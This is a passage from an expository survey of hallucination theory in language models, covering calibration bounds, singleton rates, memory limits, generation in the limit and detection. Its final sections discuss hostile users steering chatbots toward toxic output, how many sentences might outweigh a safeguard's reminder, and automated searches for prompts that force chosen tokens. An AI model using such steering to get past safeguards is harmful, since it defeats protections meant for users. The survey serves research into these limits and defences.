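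- If it rejects a share $b$ of the valid responses in the training data, a calibrated model must also generate rejected responses with probability $b$. Valid responses can supply little of this, because there are few of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/M$. Almost all of $b$ must therefore fall on errors.

The model's error rate is thus at least about $a + b$. Each half of the test contributes half of the score, so the misclassification rate is $(a+b)/2$. This is where the factor of two in the theorem comes from:

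$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \kappa$$

The fraction compares the largest number of valid responses to any prompt with the smallest number of errors. The last term, $\kappa$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates a response that the classifier accepts and how often such responses occur in the training data.

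The model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. The classifier is right about all the errors but misclassifies all the valid responses, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. The training data and the model both assign zero probability to accepted responses, so $\kappa$ is zero. With two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", the bound is $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, compared with the model's actual error rate of 99.7%.

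A model might always answer "I don't know" even though the training data always give a date. Its classifier accepts only "I don't know", so it again rejects every valid response in the test. But $\kappa$ is 1, because the model always generates an accepted response and the training data never contain one. The bound therefore falls slightly below zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

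Kalai and colleagues argue that $\kappa$ should be small after pretraining. Developers train base models to minimize cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln \hat p$ over the training data, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model gives to the text that actually occurs. Suppose one multiplied the probabilities of all accepted responses by a number $s$ and rescaled the total to 1. If the model gives accepted responses a total probability of $\hat A$ and they make up a share $A$ of the data, the loss changes by

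$$\ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\hat A\bigr) - A \ln s$$

At $s=1$ the slope of this loss is $\hat A - A$, which equals $\kappa$ up to sign. If the model gives accepted responses 90% of its probability but they make up 80% of the data, lowering $s$ slightly below 1 reduces the loss. Training that can make such adjustments will tend to bring the two percentages close together. This argument requires only a model flexible enough to make the adjustment. A match at one threshold is also a weaker condition than calibration at every probability.

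The comparison with classification also applies to errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A model that sees only the previous two words cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. Kalai and colleagues prove that if prompts beginning "She lost it" and "He lost it" are equally common, such a model is wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it is trained on. A better model removes this kind of error. For example, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, reliably counts the letter D in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-V3 does not.

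### The bound for facts seen once

In the version for arbitrary facts, each prompt asks for one fact, such as a person's birthday. The correct answer is a uniformly random choice from the possible answers, independent of the answers to other prompts. The training data contain $N$ pairs of a prompt and a response, and each response is either the correct answer or "I don't know". A fact counts towards the singleton rate if its answer appears exactly once. For any training method, with probability at least 99%,

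$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \kappa$$

For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The third depends on the amount of data. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound takes these values:

| Training examples $N$ | Value of the term in $N$ | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
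| 1,000 | 2.42 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 19.3% |

At $N = 1{,}000$, the term in $N$ is more than ten times the singleton rate, so the lower bound is negative and rules out no hallucination rate. The bound first becomes positive at about 330,000 examples. At 100 million, the term lowers the bound by only about 1.5 percentage points. Since $N$ counts only examples of the type of fact in question, a model with a very large training set could still have too few examples of a rare type for the bound to be positive.

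Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. An efficient training method exists that produces a calibrated model whose error rate, with probability at least 99%, is at most

$$\text{singleton rate} - \frac{\text{singleton rate}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 million examples of birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, this is 20.1%. A calibrated model therefore need not hallucinate much more often than the singleton rate.

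The theorem assumes that prompts follow the same distribution as the training data, and its error rate $H_\mu$ is an average over those prompts. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it fails. Error rates could also be lower, for instance if users mostly ask about famous people.

### What more data does to the bound

The table keeps the singleton rate at 20% while $N$ grows, but more data from the same source would normally reduce that rate. How fast it falls depends on how much of the source consists of rare facts.

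Power laws are a common model for such distributions, and Kalai and Vempala use one as an example of a world that meets their assumptions. Rank the facts from most to least common and let the probability of fact $i$ be proportional to $i^{-k}$, with $k$ above 1 and no limit on the number of facts. After $n$ statements, the data have probably covered the facts whose probability is well above $1/n$, which are roughly those with a rank below $n^{1/k}$. Adding up the probabilities of all later facts gives

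$$\text{missing mass} \;\propto\; \sum_{i > n^{1/k}} i^{-k} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-(1-1/k)}}{k-1}$$

The missing mass therefore shrinks as a power of the corpus size. With $k = 2$ the power is 0.5, so 100 times the data cuts the missing mass by a factor of 10. With $k = 1.25$ the power is 0.2, so the same increase cuts it by a factor of only 2.5. The next table starts from a missing mass of 20% and uses these two values of $k$, which are invented for illustration, not measured from real training data.

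| | Power 0.5 ($k = 2$) | Power 0.2 ($k = 1.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass with 100 times the data | 2% | 8% |
| Missing mass with 10,000 times the data | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Data needed to reach 1% | 400 times as much | 3.2 million times as much |

In both cases the bound approaches zero as the data grow, so the theorem does not contradict the claim that developers can make hallucination as rare as they like. In the second case, though, reaching even a 1% rate through data alone would require millions of times the text that large models are already trained on, which nobody can collect.

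Kalai and Vempala remark that under power laws a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, even as data sets grow. This fraction is a share of the distinct facts, and with $k = 2$ it is about half in any large data set. The singleton rate still falls as the data grow, because it is a share of all statements, and the number of statements grows faster than the number of distinct facts.

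The calculation also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old. Developers who have used up the well-known websites may turn to minutes of local meetings, which Kalai and Vempala suggest as a place where unremarkable facts appear only once. Adding these minutes changes the distribution and could raise the singleton rate, although the model would also learn new facts.

### Statements outside the training data

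Kalai and Vempala's proof leaves open, for another reason, whether more data might remove hallucination. The bound above uses both parts of the regularity assumption. If we assume only one of them, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, the term $3R/\delta$ grows in proportion to the number of documents. With a million true statements among a trillion, the term reaches 100% at a few thousand documents, and the bound then no longer rules out any hallucination rate.

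Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, derive a bound without this growing term. They say that a model innovates if it gives positive probability to statements that are not in its training data, and they call the total probability of such statements the innovation rate. Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data contain only true statements. They prove that the converse almost holds. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen ones. For any $\delta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

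$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta |U|}\right)$$

The proof starts from the fact that at most $K$ of the unseen statements are true. Since all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, that is one in a million. However the model distributes its probability over unseen statements, the expected share that falls on true ones is also at most one in a million. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this share exceeds 100 times that bound, or one in 10,000, is at most 1%. If 5% of the model's output consists of unseen statements, its hallucination rate is therefore at least 4.9995% with probability at least 99%.

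Das and Srivastava also prove that the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by $K+1$, with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of it on false ones, and if it instead concentrates on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false. The bound is very weak. In the example, it holds with a probability of at least 99.9999% but only guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about one in 20 million.

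Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates, because the size of the training set does not appear in either formula. This is correct, but the innovation rate can change with the data. A calibrated model has to innovate only because some facts are missing, so as the missing mass shrinks, the model can innovate less and remain calibrated. Das and Srivastava also connect their result to the missing mass, but their bound divides it by $K+1$. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the bound for a calibrated model is at most two in ten million. The calculation with power laws therefore still describes how a calibrated model's minimum rate could fall.

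This theorem counts a statement as a hallucination if the source of the training data could not produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct birthday that Wikipedia does not contain is therefore a hallucination. Most sentences a chatbot writes are new strings of words, and applying the theorem to them would make nearly all of them hallucinations. But the theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails for ordinary sentences, because grammar, arithmetic and common sense make some more likely than others. The theorem is therefore informative only about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what someone ate for lunch.

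Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from up to six previous ones, using 2,350 short customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each generated text was a review, and the share of texts that failed closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about factual errors, since a text can pass as a review even if nothing in it is true.

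### Facts that do not fit in memory

The bounds so far come from facts that appear rarely or never in the training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that a model can also hallucinate when its data contain every fact it needs. In their setting the world is closed: the training data contain all the facts, and the model may treat every other statement as false. The model only has to store which statements were in the data, but its memory is limited.

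A thought experiment shows how much memory this takes. Imagine a long numbered list of random tests, each of which accepts any given statement with probability $q$. Instead of storing the facts, the model stores the number of a test that accepts all of them. With three facts and $q = 1/2$, one test in eight accepts all three, so a suitable test should turn up among the first eight or so, and its number takes about three bits to store. With $n$ facts, about one test in $(1/q)^n$ is suitable, and storing its number takes

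$$\log_2 \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{n} = n \log_2 \frac{1}{q} \;\text{ bits}$$

This is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits per fact. The chosen test recognizes every fact, but it also accepts a share $q$ of all the false statements. Guo and Li prove that when true statements are a tiny fraction of plausible ones, no method that recognizes every fact can accept a smaller share with the same memory. With 10 bits per fact, such a method must accept at least one false statement in 1,024, and each additional bit halves that minimum.

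Guo and Li study models that have too little memory, assign a probability to each statement, and incur a logarithmic penalty for error, as in cross-entropy training. They prove that there is a unique best way to use the limited memory, in which the model gives every fact the same high confidence, gives exactly that confidence to a share $q$ of the false statements, and gives zero to all the others. Doubtful statements therefore don't get the moderate confidence that would warn users, and no confidence threshold can separate these falsehoods from the facts.

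A model can reduce such errors by rejecting some of the facts as well. If it rejects a share $a$ of the facts and accepts a share $b$ of the falsehoods, the minimum memory per fact is

$$(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b} + a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b}$$

With 10 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact has $b = 1/1{,}024$. If it may reject half of the facts, $b$ can fall to about one in 4.2 million with the same memory. Refusing to answer can therefore remove most of these hallucinations, but the model then gives considerably fewer useful answers.

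According to the formula, a model needs infinite memory to accept no falsehoods, unless it also rejects every fact. This holds only in the limit where the number of plausible statements grows without end. Guo and Li's experiments include a list of 10,000 numbers with 13 digits each. There are $10^{13}$ possible numbers, so storing the list exactly takes about 31 bits per entry, or 39 kilobytes in total. With 20 bits per entry, the best method would mistake about 9.5 million other numbers for entries on the list.

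A modern model can store far more than 39 kilobytes, so the theorem matters only if models devote too little of their memory to arbitrary facts. Guo and Li give two reasons to expect this: training methods discourage pure memorization, and facts compete for space with grammar and reasoning, which do more to reduce the training loss. This could explain the invented references that Kalai and Vempala's bound does not explain, since a fact can appear many times in the data and still be stored with too few bits.

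Their experiments support the predicted pattern. They trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. The model with one parameter per string needed about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, needed 14 to 22% more than the minimum when fine-tuned on the 13-digit numbers or on real ISBNs. In both tasks, however, the models only had to recognize strings, not answer questions.

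The hallucination rate that results from the share $q$ depends on the questions. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone whom the training data never mention, and the model checks all 365 dates against a memory of 10 bits per fact. If it accepts each date independently with probability 1/1,024, at least one date will look like a known fact about 30% of the time. With 20 bits per fact, this falls to about 0.03%. Memory therefore sets a minimum hallucination rate for a model of a given capacity, but not one that holds for all models.

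### Models that give up calibration

The lower bounds of Kalai and Vempala and of Kalai and colleagues subtract a term for miscalibration, so they weaken as a model becomes less calibrated. The cross-entropy argument for calibration applies to base models. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic graders prefer and does not require the model's probabilities to match the training data.

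Both papers support this point with the same chart, which OpenAI published in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. The chart covers a single model, which is now old. As Kalai and Vempala point out, it also measures confidence in the options A to D, while the theorems require the probability of generating a statement. The chart is reasonable evidence that later training can damage calibration, but it does not show how large $\kappa$ is in any released assistant.

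How much a model gains by giving up calibration depends on how it does so. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the birthday questions in the training distribution and responds "I don't know" to the other 20%, although the training data always give a date. This model makes no errors. Its classifier accepts all the responses it generates but only 80% of the responses in the data, so $\kappa$ is 0.2. This cancels a singleton rate of 20% in the theorem's lower bound, as it must, because the model makes no errors.

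Pretraining strongly penalizes such a model, because the model gives zero probability to the dates that actually occur for the remaining 20% of questions, which makes its cross-entropy infinite. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates has a loss of $\ln 365$, or about 5.9, on each of those questions. Guessing therefore has a far better cross-entropy than abstaining, even though the guesses are almost always wrong.

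Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. A model that answers "03-07" with complete certainty whenever it doesn't know a birthday is badly calibrated and still wrong 364 times in 365. Das and Srivastava's theorem covers this case because it doesn't assume calibration. It implies that a model can avoid hallucinating arbitrary facts only by not producing unseen ones.

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that meets this condition. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise responds "I don't know". They therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. In OpenAI's online summary of the work, they add that later training has not fully removed hallucinations, and they attribute this to tests that reward guessing.

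Guo and Li's theorem suggests that limited memory is a further obstacle. To abstain only when it should, a model has to identify which facts it has learned, and that takes memory. The database can look up whether it contains an entry, but a language model that stores its facts in too few bits will classify some false statements as facts it has learned. It can avoid most of these errors only by also declining questions that it could have answered correctly.

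## When errors can reach zero, and what is given up

A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates if that response counts as valid, and neither does one that answers only from a table of correct answers and otherwise abstains. Kalai and colleagues also mention a base model that never errs because it repeats a random document from error-free training data word for word. Such systems don't contradict the lower bounds, because each bound depends on an assumption that they can violate.

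| Lower bound | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues | The model is close to calibrated |
| Das and Srivastava | The model produces statements that are not in its training data |
| Guo and Li | The model recognizes some facts but has too little memory to store them exactly |
| Xu and colleagues | The model eventually answers a question outside its training data |
| Suzuki and colleagues (no free lunch) | Abstention is not a valid response |

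A model that only repeats its training documents, for example, is badly calibrated because it assigns zero probability to any other text, even though the source of those documents will keep producing new text.

The abstaining model and the table leave most questions unanswered, and the copying model never writes a new sentence.

### Tests that reward guessing

A more useful assistant would answer when it is likely to be right and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to build one, because most tests that rank models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. This holds even when a model guesses someone's birthday, where $p$ may be 1/365.

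Suppose two models can each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 200 and scores 800 points with no errors. The other guesses on them. If those 200 questions have four options each, guessing earns about 50 extra points and produces about 150 errors, so the guessing model ranks well ahead. If the answers are birthdays, guessing earns about half a point and produces more than 199 errors. The incentive to guess is therefore strong for multiple-choice questions but very weak for arbitrary facts, although the scoring doesn't discourage guessing there either.

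In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including the programming test SWE-bench. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, and the rating instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests will achieve little while the main tests reward guessing.

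They propose deducting points for wrong answers in the existing tests. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\lambda$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, this has to be zero at $p = t$, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, so it is worth giving. With an 80% chance, it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better. In the birthday example, the guessing model's score falls from about 800.5 to about −995, while the abstaining model's score stays at 800.

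Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold $t$. If $t$ is secret, a cautious model does best when $t$ is high and a bold model does best when it is low. If the instructions state $t$, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering exactly when its confidence is above $t$. Testers can check for this behaviour by comparing error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence figure. Some exams already penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE, and the American SAT once did.

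A threshold also limits the hallucination rate. If the model's confidence is accurate and it answers only when that confidence exceeds $t$, each answer has less than a $1-t$ chance of being wrong, so $H_\mu$ is below $1-t$. Developers could then make the rate as low as they like by raising $t$, but the model would answer fewer questions. A scoring rule can reward accurate confidence but can't guarantee that a model has it. In Guo and Li's theorem, a model with too little memory gives some falsehoods the same confidence as facts, so no threshold can separate them.

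The proposal also works poorly for long responses. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. If a model has a 95% chance of being right about each of 20 independent facts, the biography has only a 36% chance of being correct. At $t = 0.9$, the model could include just two of the facts. The researchers acknowledge that it would be natural to count the errors instead. They also acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") ignore how serious an error is, so a wrong birthday is penalized as much as a wrong dose of medicine. The categories also leave out hedged answers such as "sometime in autumn".

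It is also unclear how much the change would help ordinary users, who rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to be cautious only when a prompt mentions penalties. The 2025 paper relies on the survey of tests and reports no experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Generating new statements without errors

A model that chooses its own subject can also avoid errors without abstaining, by making only safe statements. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can do this from examples alone.

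In their setting, a language is any infinite set of strings, and the true language $K$ contains exactly the valid strings. An adversary picks $K$ from a list of candidates $L_1, L_2, \dots$ and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string. It generates in the limit if, from some step onwards, every output is a string in $K$ that the adversary has not yet shown. The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but it does not know which candidate is $K$ and gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid.

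Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates and every order of examples. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying $K$ in this setting is impossible for most lists.

A simplified version of an example in the paper shows the difference. The strings are integers, and the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each $n$, the set of integers from $n$ upwards. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, …. An algorithm that identifies $K$ must at some point guess "from 0 upwards", since that may be $K$. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the guess changes to "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. In the end every integer appears, so $K$ is the set of all integers, but the algorithm has returned to wrong guesses infinitely often. Generating is easier, because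 the number one above the largest example belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so it is always valid.

Other lists may have no string that is safe under every remaining candidate, so the algorithm needs a more general method. At step $t$, it considers the first $t$ candidates and discards any that don't contain every example. A remaining candidate is critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. The algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical candidate.

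To see why this works, suppose $K$ is candidate number $z$. Any earlier candidate that does not contain all of $K$ lacks some string of $K$, and the algorithm discards that candidate when the string appears. There are only $z-1$ earlier candidates, so after finitely many steps all those that remain contain $K$. From then on $K$ is critical, and every later critical candidate lies inside $K$, so the outputs are valid. (A program may be unable to check whether one infinite set lies inside another, so the full proof compares finite parts of the sets and gradually extends them.)

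The theorem is compatible with the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues, because that argument constructs a truth that is not on the list. The theorem gives no general limit on how many examples the algorithm needs, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for a finite list, a number fixed in advance is enough.

The main theorem extends to prompts, where the output must begin with a given string. It still holds if every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt, but for a finite list of candidates, a fixed number of examples is no longer always enough. Suppose two candidates agree on all strings that begin with $a$ and disagree on those that begin with $b$. The adversary can show any number of strings that begin with $a$ and then give the prompt $b$, about which the examples contain no information. Asking a model about a birthday that is missing from its training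 data is similar.

### The loss of breadth

The algorithm may produce only a small part of what is valid. In the example with integers, suppose $K$ is the set of all integers and the smallest example so far is −5. If the set of all integers comes first on the list, the last critical candidate is the set of integers from −5 upwards, so the algorithm will not output −6 or anything lower at this step. Smaller examples would extend the range, but the range would never cover all of $K$.

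Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether such a loss is necessary. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that it is for most lists and a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time. In the paper, the training examples are independent random draws from a distribution that covers exactly $K$. A training method is consistent if, as the data grow, the probability that the model can output anything invalid or already in the data approaches zero. It has breadth if the probability that the model can output every unseen string of $K$ approaches one. In these cases, no method has both properties. With the integers, we could use a model that can output exactly the unseen strings of $K$ to tell whether $K$ has a smallest element, which would solve the identification problem.

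This theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate. A model counts as inconsistent if it gives any positive probability to a single invalid string. Every model that samples from the full softmax is therefore inconsistent, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to produce an error.

Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that a method can have both consistency and breadth for every countable list if the training data include strings labelled as invalid. In the example, labelling −6 as invalid rules out the set of all integers and every set that starts at −6 or lower. The researchers suggest that feedback after pretraining may help for this reason.

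A less strict measure of breadth gives a more favourable result. With the strings of $K$ listed in a fixed order, it tracks the share of the first $n$ that the algorithm ever outputs. The lowest level to which this share keeps returning as $n$ grows is called the lower density. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that achieves a lower density of 1/2 for every countable list, with only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary shows one string for every string the algorithm outputs, and the two sets are not allowed to overlap. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues, because that theorem is about everything a model could output at one moment, while lower density measures what an algorithm outputs over time.

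### Rare errors that never stop

Panigrahi and colleagues allow infinitely many errors and limit only how often they occur. If $W_t$ is the number of wrong outputs in the first $t$ steps, an algorithm has a hallucination rate of at most $\beta$ when

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{W_t}{t} \le \beta$$

This means that for any positive margin, the share of wrong outputs eventually stays below $\beta$ plus that margin. A rate of zero still allows infinitely many errors, as long as their share of the outputs approaches zero. This allowance isn't needed for countable collections, so the paper is about uncountable ones, which are too large to list.

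For some of these collections, vanishingly rare errors make generation possible. Imagine an infinite tree in which every node has two children and a node in layer $d$ holds $d$ strings. Each language consists of all the strings on one infinite path down from the root. Once one string from a node appears, the node's other strings are safe to output. The algorithm has to guess only when the adversary has shown all the strings of a node, because nothing indicates which child comes next. The adversary can wait for the guess and then take the other branch, so the errors never stop. But each layer takes one more step than the layer above and costs only one error:

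| Layers completed | Steps | Errors | Share of outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 100 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 10,000 | 0.02% |

The rate approaches zero only because the nodes keep growing. If every node held four strings and had five children, the adversary could force one error in every four steps, so no algorithm could guarantee a rate below 25%. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, some collection has $\beta$ as its lowest achievable rate.

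The collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers is the extreme case. The adversary always shows a number larger than every earlier example and output. No new output appears among the later examples, so none is in $K$. The algorithm never produces a valid new string, so it cannot achieve any error rate below 100%.

Birthdays can behave in the same way if the supply of people is endless and every combination of dates is possible. A statement about one person then gives no information about anyone else. For each person, the adversary can wait until the algorithm has tried some of the 365 dates, then reveal one it has not tried. If the adversary always does this, every new statement by the algorithm is false. With random dates, as in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, a guess would be right one time in 365. The algorithm could avoid all these errors if it were allowed to abstain,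 but it has to output a statement at every step.

Allowing a model more errors does not always let it cover more of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues give a collection from which an algorithm can generate with finitely many errors and a density of zero, but for which no error rate, however high, allows a guaranteed density above zero. Their error rate can also be misleading, because it is measured over steps and not over different statements. An algorithm that repeated one true statement 99 times for each new falsehood would have an error rate of 1%, although nearly all its different statements would be false. The researchers therefore also study algorithms that are not allowed to repeat themselves, and again find a collection for every rate.

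### Detecting hallucinations from examples

Even if a model can't avoid all errors, a separate program might still detect that it makes them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is possible. The detector sees the strings of $K$ one at a time and can check whether the model can produce a given string. After each example, it guesses whether all the model's possible outputs are valid. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some step onwards.

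With correct examples alone, a detector exists for a countable list if and only if an algorithm can identify $K$, which is impossible for most lists. An algorithm that has identified $K$ can go through all strings in order and look for one that the model can output but that is not in $K$. Conversely, given a detector, an algorithm can identify $K$ by running the detector on each candidate as if the candidate were the model's set of outputs. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that contains something outside $K$, and the examples rule out every candidate that lacks part of $K$. The first candidate to pass both checks is $K$.

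In the example with integers, suppose the model can output every integer and the examples so far go down to −1,000. If $K$ is the set of all integers, the model never hallucinates, but if $K$ starts at −1,000, it does. More examples may rule out particular starting points, but they can't establish whether $K$ has one.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the impossibility with another list, the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. This example appears to be mistaken, because the greatest common divisor of the examples seen eventually identifies the right set, so by their own theorem a detector exists.

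The theorem also does not rule out checking a single response. A detector could call each statement false until that statement appears among the examples. Every true statement eventually appears and no false one does, so this detector is right in the limit. But it would reject every true statement that had not yet appeared, which makes it nearly useless in practice.

Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable list. The detector receives every string with a label that marks it as valid or invalid, and reports hallucination once it sees an invalid string that the model can output. If such a string exists, it arrives after finitely many steps, but until then the detector wrongly reports that the model is free of errors. Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for training with human feedback, though the support is limited because real feedback covers few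 statements and contains mistakes. A model that samples from the full softmax can output every string, so we know in advance that it hallucinates. It is more useful to ask how often it does so, and the researchers suggest studying whether a detector can tell if errors exceed a chosen density.

### Steering away from unwanted output

Some safeguards act while a model generates text. Soatto and colleagues consider a chatbot with a classifier $\phi$ that scores toxic sentences near 1 and others near 0. A hostile user tries to get a toxic sentence from the chatbot in as few turns as possible. Labelled examples help here too. The researchers argue that the user needs at least as many turns against a classifier whose training included toxic sentences as against one trained only on harmless sentences. But they do not expect filtering inputs and outputs to provide a guarantee, because the classifier's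 boundary is not sharp and the filter may act too late.

They propose that the system add its own input at every turn. Apart from random sampling, the text window then changes according to

$$\mathbf{x}(k+1) = F_w(\mathbf{x}(k), u(k), v(k))$$

where $u(k)$ is what the user adds and $v(k)$ is what the system adds, such as a hidden reminder to "be nice". The system should choose $v(k)$ so that a hostile user needs as many turns as possible, while changing the conversation as little as possible for everyone else. It can simulate many continuations of an unfinished sentence, estimate how often they end in toxic text, and intervene before the chatbot gets there.

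This safeguard is a design that has not been tested. Soatto and colleagues do not expect anyone to solve the optimization exactly for current chatbots. Their formula for penalizing interventions also seems not to work as they intend. It multiplies the size of the change by $e^{\phi}-1$, which is zero when $\phi$ is zero, so changing harmless text carries no penalty.

The safeguard changes the system that the user is steering, so a proof that users can steer $F_w$ to any sentence when they alone supply input doesn't apply to a system that responds with inputs of its own. Whether an output becomes unreachable depends on how the safeguard works. If it only adds text to the prompt and the model still samples from the full softmax, every string keeps a positive probability. A hostile user may also be able to outweigh the added text. In the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, if a single reminder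 lowers the log odds of the undesired component by 10, the user needs five more sentences to offset it, assuming each raises the log odds by 2. A fresh reminder at every turn could be harder to overcome.

Only a rule that sets probabilities to zero removes an output completely. The greedy and near-certainty readings of the elicitation claim then fail for that output in the complete system, even if they hold for the model inside it. Blocking "03-07" everywhere would stop a system from wrongly giving it as Kalai's birthday, but would also stop it from copying the string on request or giving the birthday of someone born on that date. Blocking the string only where it is false would avoid this, but would require a reliable way to tell when it is false.

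## Experiments that search for a prompt producing a chosen output

Blocking an output is only necessary if some prompt would otherwise produce it. The theorems about reachable outputs do not establish whether a typed prompt can make a complete model produce a given output. Researchers can investigate this by choosing an output, running an automated search for a prompt, and checking whether the model produces the chosen output. Bhargava and colleagues, who also proved the limit for a single attention layer, made the first systematic measurements of this kind in 2023.

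### Reaching a single token

Each experiment started with a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and a target for the next token. It then searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. The experiments tested three base models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

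To express the results, they define a measure called $k$-$\epsilon$ controllability. Let $D$ be a distribution over pairs of a starting text $x_0$ and a target $y$, and let $R^k(x_0)$ be the set of outputs that prompts of at most $k$ tokens can produce from $x_0$. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on $D$ if

$$\Pr_{(x_0, y) \sim D}\left[\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\right] \le \epsilon$$

If prompts of up to ten tokens can reach 97 of every 100 targets, the model is controllable with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$. The measure is an average over targets, so the same model can have a small $\epsilon$ for one set of targets and a large one for another. The researchers used three sets, with these shares of targets reached:

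| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that follows in Wikitext | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considers likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A random token from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first row reports the least demanding test, because base models learn to predict text of this kind and the correct token is often likely before anyone adds a prompt. The second row pools all 75 tokens, so the search may have reached some of them much less than 85% of the time. It is also based on only 25 passages for the smaller models and ten for Falcon-40b.

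The 616 random targets in the third row come closest to the elicitation claim, because most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense after a given passage. The search failed for more than half of them, but it made some of the least likely tokens the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets it reached, those the model had ranked low did not need noticeably longer prompts than those it had ranked high. A low initial probability therefore does not reliably prevent a chosen prompt from producing a token.

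For the first two sets of targets, each additional token allowed in the prompt cut the share of unreached targets by roughly the same factor. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

### Searches that fail

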